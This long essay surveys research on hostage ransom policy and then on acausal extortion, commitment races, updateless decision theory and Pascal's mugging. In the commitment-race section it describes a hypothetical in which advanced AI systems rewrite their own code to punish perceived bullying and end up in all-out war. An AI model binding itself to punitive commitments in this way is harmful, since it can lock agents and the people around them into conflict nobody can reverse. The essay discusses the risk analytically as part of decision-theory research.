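In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) looked for a deterrent effect in a database of terrorist incidents. The database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Jenkins sees no clear pattern, and warns that an average of eight a year is too few to support confident conclusions. It also lists 149 British, 143 French and 108 German victims,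 so the two countries with the clearest policies of refusal, the United States and Britain, have the most victims.

Jenkins had compared governments' responses to kidnapping in earlier research for the RAND Corporation in the 1970s. Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one in 1970. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina refused such demands, but companies in Argentina paid. Kidnappings continued in all three countries but had declined by the mid-1970s. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the suppression, often brutal, of the groups responsible.

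In Argentina, refusal seems to have led kidnappers to switch from officials to business executives, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Sandler and Arce describe a similar shift by terrorists from hijacking to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. A target that refuses may therefore receive fewer threats because the threats shift to someone else.

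The main evidence for deterrence comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate and allows that rate to change at dates estimated from the data. They applied it to three groups of countries:

- the United States and the United Kingdom
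- the European Union without the United Kingdom
- ten countries that reportedly pay, among them France, Germany, Italy and Spain

They estimate that kidnappers' successes in negotiation encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26% to 57% more between 1978 and 2013. According to Jenkins, the 87% is the increase that the United States and the United Kingdom avoided by refusing to pay. This is an estimate of what would have happened under another policy, so it is compatible with the number of kidnapped Americans never visibly falling.

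Eight of the ten paying countries were also in the European Union, so the results for those two groups are not independent. The rise in European victims could also have another explanation. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. Ransoms and kidnappings could both have risen there because al-Qaeda was growing.

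Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman reached a different conclusion in *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), written for the think tank New America. They found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The paper uses public sources to track 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage from 2001 onwards, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French people and 137 Britons. Italy, France and the United Kingdom have populations of similar size and had similar numbers of people taken, although only the United Kingdom refuses to pay. But a fair comparison would need to account for how many people from each country were working in dangerous places, and those figures are hard to get.

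### Why the studies disagree

Kidnappers may not know their victims' nationality until after the capture. Jenkins reports a 2015 study for West Point in which Loertscher and Milton found that nationality seemed to affect what happened to hostages but not who was taken. Criminal gangs in some countries seize anyone they can and sell the hostages to terrorists. *Four Myths About Ransoms*, an opinion article, points out that the jihadist group ISIS made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until many months after capturing them.

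If kidnappers can't choose by nationality, a comparison between countries could miss a real effect of paying ransoms. Every ransom makes kidnapping foreigners more profitable, whoever pays it, and the extra victims come from both refusing and paying countries. Loertscher and Milton allow that ransoms may encourage groups to expand in this way. New America's finding would then be compatible with a large fall in kidnappings if every country refused. It would still count against the claim that one country protects its own citizens by refusing on its own.

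The countries also differ less in practice than in their declared policies. Jenkins gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won concessions, from the data that Brandt and colleagues used:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

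In the earlier period, kidnappers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the ten countries that supposedly pay. Jenkins suggests that other governments made some of these concessions and that the United States made others secretly, as when it sold arms to Iran to free hostages in Lebanon. After 2001, kidnappers still won concessions in about a tenth of cases involving Americans, compared with about a quarter of cases involving citizens of the ten countries. Nobody has observed what happens when kidnappers never gain anything by taking a country's citizens hostage.

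Even these figures may miss private payments and deals that governments deny. The American policy binds only the government, and families and employers have often paid. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most of them were criminals who wanted cash and didn't care who paid. Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time, but he sees little apparent effect and adds that a ban might simply lead people to negotiate in secret.

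The studies also disagree about what else deters kidnappers. Jenkins considers arresting kidnappers and destroying their organisations the most powerful deterrent. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. The two sources may be describing different kinds of kidnapper, since a gang that wants to spend its ransom has more to fear from the police than a group that values martyrdom.

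### What happens to the people who are taken

Refusal is associated with much worse outcomes for hostages. In New America's data, captors murdered 90 Westerners, including 41 Americans and 14 Britons. Americans made up about a fifth of the hostages but almost half of those murdered. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding the United Kingdom), 33% of their British hostages and 25% of their American hostages.

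Some of this gap reflects who the captors were. Comparing hostages held by the same group avoids that problem. In Syria, ISIS released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages but none of its four Americans. It murdered three of the Americans, and the fourth died in captivity. But the numbers are small, and Jenkins points out that jihadists were intensely hostile to the United States, which fought wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and later bombed ISIS. They may have killed Americans for revenge. France had a similar reputation among jihadists, though, and Loertscher and Milton found that its citizens were released much more often than Americans.

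France also offers a comparison over time, because in 2010 it resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Of the 16 French deaths in New America's database, 12 came after the first raid under this policy. It is hard to say how many of them resulted from refusing to pay. At least five of the hostages died in rescue attempts or because their captors retaliated for raids or threatened raids, and France continued to pay some ransoms, including to ISIS in 2014. Rescues are dangerous in general, and one in five attempts to free hostages from jihadists ended in the hostage's death.

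Refusing to pay for a while can lower the ransom. Harichandan (2022), in *Counter-Terrorism Efforts by Government in case of hostage taking*, describes a study by Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy of captives whom Spanish negotiators ransomed from North African pirates. Each additional year in captivity reduced the ransom by 8%. The delay may have convinced the pirates that the buyers placed a low value on the captive, but it also kept the captive imprisoned longer.

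### Fewer hostages or fewer deaths

A policy of refusal can reduce kidnappings and still lead to more deaths. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Brandt and colleagues estimate that a willingness to concede would have led to 87% more kidnappings. If so, 187 Americans would have been taken for every 100 taken under the present policy. If their captors had killed 12% of them, about 22 would have died instead of 47.

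This calculation assumes that policy explains the whole difference in death rates. The result can reverse if captors would have killed many Americans anyway. Since 47 deaths among 187 hostages is a rate of about 25%, refusal saved American lives only if more than about a quarter of American hostages would still have died under a government willing to pay. No study has established whether they would have. The two estimates also cover different sets of kidnappings, since the 47% applies only to jihadist captors.

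Deaths are also only part of the harm. The additional 87 people would have spent months or years in captivity, and their captors could have used the ransoms to buy weapons. Jenkins regards denying terrorists money as a reason for the American policy even if the policy deters no one. New America replies that kidnapping Westerners was only a minor source of income for ISIS. With *r*, *p*, *d* and *h* as before, the kidnapping studies give a rough estimate of *r*/*p*, about 0.53 on the figures above. They don't give one for *d*/*h*, which depends on how one values a life, a year of captivity and a ransom spent on weapons.

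### From kidnappers to predictors

A kidnapper who seizes whoever is at hand and learns the hostage's nationality later is nearly the opposite of a perfect predictor. He already has the hostage by the time a government's policy matters to him, so refusing to pay can no longer prevent the threat and may lead him to carry it out. The weak evidence that refusal deters kidnappers therefore gives little reason to think it would fail against a threatener who predicts how her targets will respond before she chooses them, as in mechanical blackmail. It is more informative about threateners who have to guess, including people trying to model one another without contact.

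Kidnappers also face governments that are themselves unsure what they will do. A predictor with an agent's source code could tell whether a vow to refuse payment was sincere, but it would also see any exception the agent had made for unusually valuable hostages, even if the agent had never disclosed it.

The incentives in kidnapping carry over better to acausal extortion. Guerrillas in Brazil raised their demands after the government met the first ones, and guerrillas in Argentina shifted to targets who paid. Kidnappers rely on a target's reputation for paying, which they learn from earlier cases. A predictor can learn whether a target would pay from the target's decision procedure, before anyone has paid.

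Holding hostages brings a group publicity and embarrasses its enemies whether or not anyone pays, which helps make kidnappers indifferent to refusal. These rewards depend on an audience. A threat that only its target ever deduces brings no publicity, so an extortionist has one less reason to make it to someone known to refuse.

Data on kidnapping exist because governments and armed groups have dealt with each other many times and outsiders could record the results. Nobody can count the acausal threats that agents who pay and agents who refuse would receive. An agent would have to estimate both numbers by reasoning about possible threateners, and that same reasoning would make it aware of their threats.

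## Why updateless and functional agents are exposed, and whether not thinking about threateners helps

An agent that reasons about distant threateners to decide how to treat them gives them a way to influence it. Agents that follow UDT or FDT seem especially vulnerable to this influence because, under both theories, an agent should take account of others who model it, wherever they are.

### Exposure and surrender

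Suppose two agents live in separate universes, and one values time while the other values space. The space-valuer plans to destroy 5 units of what the time-valuer wants, in its own universe, unless the time-valuer gives up 1 unit to make some space. The time-valuer works out that this plan exists.

- Under CDT, nothing the time-valuer does can change what happens in the other universe. Complying costs it 1 unit and achieves nothing, so it refuses.
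- Under EDT, complying is good evidence that the space-valuer predicted compliance and left the 5 units alone. The time-valuer prefers losing 1 unit to losing 5, so it complies.
- Under UDT and FDT, the time-valuer's decision procedure also fixes what the space-valuer's model of it does. Its choice therefore matters in the other universe, and it has to take the plan into account.

CDT protects an agent only from threats of this kind, so a designer who chose it to guard against acausal threats would leave the agent open to the threats that people actually make. A CDT agent pays whenever paying will cause the threatener to hold back, as the earlier program does after reading the later one's code. In Schwarz's example of ordinary blackmail, Donald pays Stormy hush money because refusing and exposing her as a blackmailer would also reveal his own indiscretion.

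The usual reply is that an agent exposed to threats can still refuse them. If the space-valuer adopts its plan only when it predicts compliance, the time-valuer loses 1 unit by having a policy of complying and nothing by having a policy of refusing. Under UDT the time-valuer refuses, as in mechanical blackmail, and the space-valuer gains nothing by making the plan. So the exposure argument shows only that someone could try to extort a UDT agent, and whether the extorter gains from trying depends on the agent's policy.

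### Threateners who punish every refuser

This reply assumes that the threatener's plan depends on what the target would do. But the threatener can choose a policy too, and it might punish every refuser, including those it knew would refuse. In the example of the two programs, the later program demands $1,000. Carrying out its threat would cost it $500 and would cost the earlier program $10,000.

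| | Threatener spares known refusers | Threatener punishes every refuser |
|---|---|---|
| Target refuses | Threatener $0, target $0 | Threatener −$500, target −$10,000 |
| Target pays | Threatener +$1,000, target −$1,000 | Threatener +$1,000, target −$1,000 |

The target does better to pay if the threatener is certain to punish refusers, and the threatener does better to spare the target if the target is certain to refuse. The top left and bottom right cells are therefore both stable, since neither side can gain by changing only its own policy. UDT does not determine which of these cells the two programs end up in, because each program chooses the policy that looks best according to its prior, which includes beliefs about how the other program chooses. A target will refuse if it expects threateners to adapt to its policy, and pay if it expects them to punish refusers regardless.

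The target could commit to ignoring any commitment that a threatener makes in order to influence it. A policy of refusing every threat does this. But the threatener could commit to punishing refusers regardless of any such commitment, and the target could commit to ignoring that too. Because each side can always respond in this way, neither can win by wording its commitment more cleverly. A side that fixes its policy without regard to the other gets its way if the other adapts, but both suffer if neither does.

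A threatener can always keep its $0 by making no threats, but a target cannot guarantee its own safety by refusing to pay. With these figures, punishing every refuser is profitable only if more than a third of targets pay. But a threatener that wrongly expected most targets to pay might already have bound itself to punish refusers, so it could still hurt a target that never pays, even though it could not profit from that target.

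### Why reasoning alone does not settle who yields

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 0, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −10 if they crash. A commenter on Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) uses this game to argue that no theory of rational choice can be best against every opponent.

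The argument begins with a driver who faces a rock that always "goes straight". Under any sensible theory, the driver should swerve. Now suppose a single ideal theory gave a unique answer in every game. If two drivers in identical positions both followed it, it would have to treat them alike, for example by having them toss a shared coin to decide who swerves. With the payoffs above, each would get −0.5 on average. The rock gets 0 against the same drivers, so it does better against followers of the ideal theory than they do against one another. But two rocks would crash and get −10 each, so whether it is better to behave like a rock depends on how the other drivers behave.

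In ordinary Chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel first. "First" needs a different meaning when two agents share no clock. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that in many situations the flow of information matters more than the order of events. Game theorists call two players' choices simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if they choose on different days.

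A threatener created long after its target can therefore move first, if the target works out the threatener's policy and adapts to it. The target moves first if the threatener models it, finds a settled policy of refusal and gives up. They cannot both wait for the other. If each program only runs the other and responds to the result, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever reaches a decision.

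### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when agents compete to move first in this sense. He considers agents that judge their choices only by expected consequences and do not care whether someone created their situation maliciously. Such an agent threatens others when it expects them to give in without retaliating, and it gives in to credible threats unless it has a strong enough reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, the one that committed first can largely control the other.

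Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the others have committed to, even though it knows least then about the world and about what the others will accept. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing slightly earlier than the others. If two of them commit without knowing about each other's commitments, they may both be locked into a conflict that neither can back out of.

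In Kokotajlo's main example, two advanced AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand for more than its share under the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying, and the other sets the limit using the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*. Both are standard rules for dividing the gains from a deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the other gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

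Suppose the two systems have $100 to divide, but the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first gets about $67 and the second about $33, two thirds of the most each could gain. If the first system insists on $67 and the second on $50, each sees the other as a bully. Kokotajlo imagines them meeting years after making their commitments and ending up in all-out war, although both had only meant to protect themselves.

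Kokotajlo thinks that reasoning about distant agents makes commitment races more dangerous. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Others may also be able to observe an agent's reasoning, in which case it cannot bluff and is under pressure to commit before thinking further. One objection is that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI system could bind itself simply by altering its code, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. Things would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that he could not commit to it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem,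 and does not claim that disaster is the default outcome.

An agent gains by racing to commit first only if others will adapt to its commitments. If most agents refused to concede to anyone who had committed early to gain an advantage, such commitments would lead only to conflict. This gives some reason to expect fewer races than Kokotajlo's description suggests. But refusing to concede is itself a commitment, which an agent has the same reason to make early, and an agent that refuses must still decide which demands are fair.

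### Dai's doubts about UDT

Dai, who first sketched UDT, was no longer sure by 2023 that it was on the right track. His post that year lists open problems, several of which bear on extortion. One is that commitment races also arise over logical facts, such as what another program will output. UDT is usually defined for an agent that can work out the value of every policy at once, but a real agent has to think before it can choose a policy, and what it learns by thinking can weaken its bargaining position just as an observation can. Dai says it is unclear how to make an agent updateless about what it learns this way.

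UDT also assumes that an agent knows its own source code and can use it to work out which other agents' decisions are linked to its own. People lack this knowledge, and Dai asks how they should reason about these links. People therefore have no agreed method for finding out whether a distant agent's choice depends on theirs.

In another of his problems, most of a population are UDT agents and a few are CDT agents that nobody can identify. They are paired at random to play the prisoner's dilemma once. With Soares and Fallenstein's payoffs, and one CDT agent for every nine UDT agents, a UDT agent cooperates and gets 1.8 on average, while a CDT agent defects and gets 2.8. The UDT agents would do worse if they all defected, but the link between their decisions also lets the CDT agents exploit them. One commenter thought this was not a serious problem for UDT, because it is always an advantage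 if others wrongly believe that your choice is linked to theirs.

The commenter who described the rock was more optimistic about UDT. In their model, each agent first tries for the best outcome it can imagine, then gradually lowers its demands until they are compatible with someone else's. Two similar agents then reach a deal that wastes nothing, though very different agents may not. An agent that lowers its demands more slowly can get a larger share. The commenter admitted that some of these ideas were half-baked, and Dai still considered most of the problems he had raised wide open.

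### Updateless agents that revise their priors

Some researchers have tried to make UDT less rigid. LessWrong's reference page *Open-Minded Updatelessness* explains that UDT works well in clearly defined problems that have high prior probability, but that in some senses a UDT agent does not learn. Suppose Omega asked every week for another $100 because of the same coin toss, and would have given the agent $10,000 every week if the coin had landed heads. A UDT agent would pay for as long as Omega kept asking, because its prior still gives heads a 50% chance. An open-minded agent may change some of its probabilities, but it does not update fully on what it observes.

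Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), work out one version for an agent that thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. In their example, Alice plays Chicken, with the payoffs given above, against a predictor that moves first and forecasts her policy perfectly. If her policy is to swerve when she sees the predictor go straight, it goes straight and she gets −1. She does better with a policy of always going straight, because the predictor then swerves and she gets 0.

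Now add a "crazy" predictor that goes straight whatever Alice's policy is, like a threatener that punishes every refuser. If *p* is her prior probability of facing this predictor, her two policies are worth

$$U(\text{always go straight}) = -10p \qquad U(\text{swerve if the predictor goes straight}) = -1$$

so she should be ready to swerve if *p* is above 10%. The figures in the table of threats above give the same threshold. Paying always costs the target $1,000, and refusing costs it $10,000 if the threatener punishes every refuser, so it should pay if the probability of meeting such a threatener is above 10%.

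Suppose Alice decided to go straight before the possibility of a crazy predictor had occurred to her, and she thinks of it only when she sees a predictor go straight. If she is closed-minded, she keeps to her plan and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start if she had thought of this possibility, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. She does not count the predictor's move as evidence that it is crazy. If the revised prior puts *p* above 10%, she swerves.

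A normal predictor can take advantage of this. It foresees that going straight will make Alice think of the crazy predictor and then swerve, so it goes straight. Because she is willing to reconsider, she loses to an opponent that would otherwise have swerved. A threatener could do the same to a target that had decided to refuse, by drawing its attention to a kind of threatener it had never considered.

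Macé and colleagues also define a cautious version of Alice, who revises her policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. In this example she always goes straight, even though being ready to swerve is the better policy according to her revised prior. They show more generally that an agent cannot always both follow the best policy according to its revised prior and stay safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer to follow the revised prior and accept the risk, and they leave open when an open-minded agent would want to make itself closed-minded.

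### Declining to model threateners

If new ideas can weaken a target's position, it may seem safer not to think about threateners. A target that never works out a threatener's policy behaves the same whether or not the threatener has one, so punishing it would cost the later program $500 and bring in nothing. Being out of town does not help Schelling's target once the threat is irrevocable, but a sender who knows beforehand that nobody can reach the target has no reason to make the threat. In the acausal case, the target doesn't need to advertise that it is unreachable, because a predictor can find that out for itself.

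A driver in Chicken can do something similar by putting on a blindfold, because the other driver then gains nothing by throwing out their steering wheel. But the blindfolded driver still has to choose between swerving and going straight, without knowing what is coming. If they go straight, they will crash into any rock on the road. Likewise, threateners can still model a target that doesn't model them. The target has in effect committed to acting on what it already believed, and this commitment can clash with someone else's.

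*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally relied on this defence, arguing that an artificial superintelligence could easily resist acausal influence: "just don't simulate the other until you commit." Within days its author withdrew that claim after finding a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might work, now because it would keep a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into a disaster. Committing without first thinking about the other side is risky in any case, because an agent that has not considered what others regard as fair may make a demand that they will fight over.

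### What a target gives up by not looking

The most obvious drawback is lost trade. The time-valuer gets 10 units if it trades with the space-valuer and only 1 if it never thinks about distant agents. It would struggle to model traders while ignoring threateners, because it can't easily tell them apart in advance. To trade safely, it has to know whether its partner would withhold the favour from an agent that did nothing in return. It would discover a threat the same way, by working out how the other agent treats those who don't cooperate.

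An agent that tries not to learn about threateners may also have to avoid game theory and the question of how other minds might evolve, since studying either could teach it something about them. Avoiding all such subjects would make its ordinary decisions worse, and it might handle an ordinary threat badly. An ideal UDT agent doesn't need to avoid them. It has already chosen how to respond to anything it might learn, so it can discover a threat and still refuse. Avoidance makes more sense for an agent that might not keep to its policy or hasn't finished choosing one. Such an agent could decide how it wants to bargain in general before it considers any particular threatener, although even this may teach it more than it wanted to know.

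A threatener might also predict what the target would do if it thought about the threat. This prediction is useless to the threatener if the target never will. But suppose there is a probability *t* that the target will one day consider the threat, and that it would then pay. If the later program cannot tell who has considered its threat, punishing everyone who doesn't pay is again profitable if *t* is above one third, so a target that never thought about the threat would suffer anyway. If the program can tell, it has no reason to punish targets that never considered the threat, so their ignorance protects them.

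If the target would refuse after thinking, however, the threatener cannot gain anything from it, whether or not it ever considers the threat. Not thinking about the threat gives such a target little extra protection, except against threateners that punish only refusers who understood the threat. A target that would give in is safe only as long as nobody tells it about the threat, and a threatener that can send messages has a reason to tell it, much as the normal predictor has a reason to go straight at Alice.

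A threatener could also decide to count deliberate avoidance as refusal. This would do little to change the behaviour of a target that really avoids the subject, because the target would never learn that the threatener punishes avoidance. It could influence only those who had already thought about the threatener in some detail. Just hearing of acausal extortion does not put a person in that position. A person who decides not to pursue the subject also gives up few chances to trade, because trading with a distant agent would require equally detailed knowledge.

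## Threats from agents that may not exist

UDT can require an agent to take account of threateners it knows do not exist, because the agent's prior includes worlds it has since ruled out. For the same reason, the agent pays Omega after the coin lands tails, even though it could have received the reward only on heads.

In a version of the problem with a punishment instead of a reward, a coin toss decides whether a threatener will ever be born. If the coin lands heads, she is born and destroys $10,000 of the target's money unless she predicts that the target would have burned $100 after tails. The coin lands tails, so she is never born. Before the toss, a policy of burning the money after tails has an expected loss of $50, and a policy of keeping it has an expected loss of $5,000. A UDT agent therefore burns $100 to satisfy someone who will never exist, while a CDT or EDT agent keeps it.

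This result assumes she would punish every agent that refuses. If she would spare those she expected to refuse, the UDT agent would keep the money. She would also need an unusual motive, because the money burns in a world that doesn't contain her. Most agents probably care only about what happens in their own world, which is a reason to give threateners like her little weight.

### Adding up opposed demands

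Suppose that complying with a demand costs the target *c*, in worlds with a total prior weight of *w*<sub>0</sub>. Some possible agents would harm the target if it refused: agent *i* has prior weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and would do harm *h<sub>i</sub>*. Others would harm it if it complied: agent *j* has prior weight *v<sub>j</sub>* and would do harm *k<sub>j</sub>*. Under UDT, the target complies if

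$$\sum_i w_i h_i - \sum_j v_j k_j > w_0\, c$$

Each possible agent thus counts in proportion to its prior weight times the harm it would do. Threateners who would spare a known refuser do not belong in the first sum. An ordinary agent that saw no sign of a threatener for a century would think the threatener less likely to exist, but the threatener's weight in this sum would stay the same.

Suppose the target can build a statue for $1. One possible agent, a statue-lover, would do $1,000,000 of damage to it for not building the statue. Another, a statue-hater, would do the same damage if it built one. Neither exists in the target's own world, which has a prior weight of almost 1. If *p* is the weight of the statue-lover and *q* the weight of the statue-hater, the two policies are worth

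$$V(\text{build}) = -1 - 1{,}000{,}000\,q \qquad V(\text{don't build}) = -1{,}000{,}000\,p$$

so the target builds only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one in a million.

| Weight of statue-lover | Weight of statue-hater | Damage each would do | Build | Don't build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | $1 million | −$2 | −$1 |
| 3 in a million | 1 in a million | $1 million | −$2 | −$3 |
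| 1.001 in a million | 1 in a million | $1 million | −$2 | −$1.001 |
| 1.001 in a million | 1 in a million | $1 trillion | −$1,000,001 | −$1,001,000 |

When the weights are equal, the threats cancel and the target keeps its dollar. A difference of one in a billion between the weights is too small to matter if the damage is $1 million, but it determines the result if the damage is $1 trillion.

Such threats do not necessarily cancel out. For every agent that would punish refusal, one can describe another with the same powers that would punish compliance, but the two need not have the same weight. Many researchers favour priors that give simpler worlds more weight, with each extra bit in a world's shortest description halving its weight. No-mega, which rewards people for refusing Omega, is harder to describe than Omega because its description has to include Omega's. A reply in the discussion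 *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* accordingly says that under a broad prior, an agent would pay Omega, the mugger, because it is likelier to exist than its opposite.

### The many-gods reply to Pascal's wager

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the 17th century that people should believe in God, because an eternity in heaven is worth far more than the time religion takes. A common objection, repeated in the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, is that many religions promise eternal bliss to their own believers and eternal punishment to everyone else. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky adds a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven.

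He thinks this objection works well against the original wager, because its rewards are supposedly infinite and one can easily argue that infinities of the same size cancel. Finite harms cancel only if the weights and the harms balance almost exactly. For the statue-lover and the statue-hater, this happens only in the top row of the table.

*Extortion and Pascal's Wager*, a short post on LessWrong, offers a different reply: treat the threat of hell as extortion and ignore a god who makes it, but respond to one who offers heaven. This reply would work even if only one god were possible, but it assumes that he makes threats only when he expects people to give in.

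One commenter on the post objected that many modern Christians regard hell as a fact about the universe and not as a punishment. Hell would then be more like a natural hazard, which a policy of refusal does nothing to prevent. Another commenter asked why anyone should refuse a threat just because it is acausal extortion. They thought that if the threatener were real and the target could not stop it, the sane response would be to cooperate. Again, whether cooperating makes sense depends on whether the threatener would punish someone it knew would refuse.

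### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky's own case has finite stakes. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a compact notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

The mugger can state this number in a few symbols, so a prior that favours simplicity does not penalise it much. If his whole story took 1,000 bits to describe, its prior probability would be about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup>. But a tower of only four threes already has about 3.6 trillion digits, so multiplying the harm by the probability still gives an expected loss vastly greater than five dollars.

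Yudkowsky would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay, but could not say what principle justified refusing. He worried about an AI system that did the calculation literally. Unless the probabilities of different scenarios cancelled exactly, tiny differences between them would determine everything it did.

Some readers thought the possibilities did cancel, since refusing might save the people as easily as kill them. Others replied that people tell the truth more often than chance would predict, so the mugger's words are at least weak evidence. But he claims not to be an ordinary person, and he has an obvious motive to lie. Another commenter pointed out that anyone who took such threats seriously would obey anyone who named a large enough number.

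A mugger speaks to his target in person. He loses almost nothing by bluffing, but the target can look for evidence that he is lying. A merely possible threatener sends no message, so it cannot lie, and its importance depends entirely on the target's prior. The mugger has already made his demand, but whether a possible threatener makes a threat at all can depend on what the target is disposed to do.

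Pascal's mugging and threats from agents that may not exist both become hard problems when the threatened harm can grow faster than its probability shrinks. The remedies proposed for Pascal's mugging therefore also apply to these threats.

### What the remedies cost

A *bounded utility function* limits how good or bad any outcome can count for an agent. If the limit equals the loss of $1 billion, the agent has no reason to pay even $1 to a threatener with a weight below one in a billion, whatever the threat. But many such threateners making the same demand could together give it a reason to pay. The limit also makes the agent insensitive to real differences. If the loss of 10 billion lives already reaches the limit, the agent will spend nothing to keep a loss of 20 billion from growing to 30 billion.

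A second remedy is to assign a lower prior probability to claims of great influence. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* describes a version in which the chance that someone can affect 10<sup>*n*</sup> people is roughly 1 in 10<sup>*n*</sup>. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number, because the probability falls as fast as the harm rises. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, likewise proposes a prior that shrinks in line with the claimed payoff.

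This penalty can make an agent disregard very strong evidence. Suppose someone finds evidence that is a billion times more likely if their choice will affect 10<sup>20</sup> people than if it won't. They would still give the claim a probability of only about 1 in 10<sup>11</sup>. The penalty may also be too weak when there are many possible threateners. If there is one for each value of *n*, each adds about one person to the expected number harmed, and the total has no limit. A slightly steeper penalty would keep the total finite.

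Yudkowsky considered penalising hypotheses that require a lot of computation, which would make the mugger's simulation very improbable. But the penalty would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real galaxies. He called the penalty a hack that solves the problem and asked whether it was true.

An agent could also ignore any probability below some threshold. One objection, from the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, is that whether the agent ignores a risk may then depend on how it describes the risk. Suppose a thousand possible threateners make the same demand, each with a weight of one in a billion. If the threshold is one in ten million, the agent ignores each one when it describes them separately. If it describes them as a single group, their combined weight is one in a million, and the agent must take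 them into account.

### Statues to impossible gods

Even with limits on harms and probabilities, an agent must still decide which worlds to include in the sum. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to following policies that one would have wanted to commit to, but he asks what state of knowledge one should choose them from. An agent could choose as if the coin had not yet been tossed, as if it were still in its childhood or as if it had not yet been born. It could even choose as if it were unsure whether 2 + 2 = 5.

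Carlsmith imagines a soul about to enter a random world and wonders what policy it should commit to. Perhaps it should pay the driver who rescues it from the desert, or refuse to get into the car, to discourage its younger self from going into the desert. Perhaps it should carve the desert sand into statues of square circles and then burn itself as an offering to the average of all logically impossible gods.

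The joke follows from the same calculation as the statue example. If the prior includes worlds where mathematics is different, it also includes gods who could exist only in those worlds. Their demands conflict, but unless they cancel exactly, an agent reasoning from that prior would have to work out which demands outweigh the others and obey them. The principle of Guaranteed Payoffs would rule this out, but an agent that follows UDT has given up that principle. Carlsmith doesn't think this is a decisive objection to such theories, but he says it is extremely unclear what they recommend.

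Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* warns that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably "obey random imperatives from imaginary Gods" and fail to learn. A commenter asked whether ordinary agents have the same problem, since one might avoid apples all its life, expecting a god to reward it after death. Ordinary agents do have this problem with gods whose existence is compatible with everything they observe, but a UDT agent can also end up obeying gods whose existence it has disproved.

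Armstrong's work on *acausal trade* suggests a limit on such commitments. He argues that an agent has a reason to become one that pays Omega as long as it does so before the coin lands, because it may profit from the change. But it cannot make this change before it exists, and by the time it could agree to a deal with agents that might have existed in its place, it already knows that it has nothing to gain. "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late", he writes. Similarly, an agent that can quickly check whether 17 × 19 is 323 should do so before committing itself.

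By the same reasoning, an agent has no reason to obey a threatener if it already knew, when it first became able to make commitments, that the threatener didn't exist. The agent would still refuse a real predictor's letter and give some weight to distant threateners that may exist. But the rule departs from UDT in Nesov's original case, because an agent that first thinks about counterfactual mugging when Omega announces tails would keep its $100.

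Armstrong allows some exceptions. An agent might care about what happens in worlds where it never existed, if it thinks they are real. A large network of existing agents might enforce deals made before an agent existed. An agent might also be unsure whether it is a simulation that someone is using to negotiate such a deal.

### Whether a simple prior favours either side

Descriptions of threateners and benefactors are about equally long. For example, "harm it unless it builds a statue" is about as short as "reward it if it builds a statue". Both would also give the target a reason to build, so that choice depends on whether agents that want statues outweigh agents that don't.

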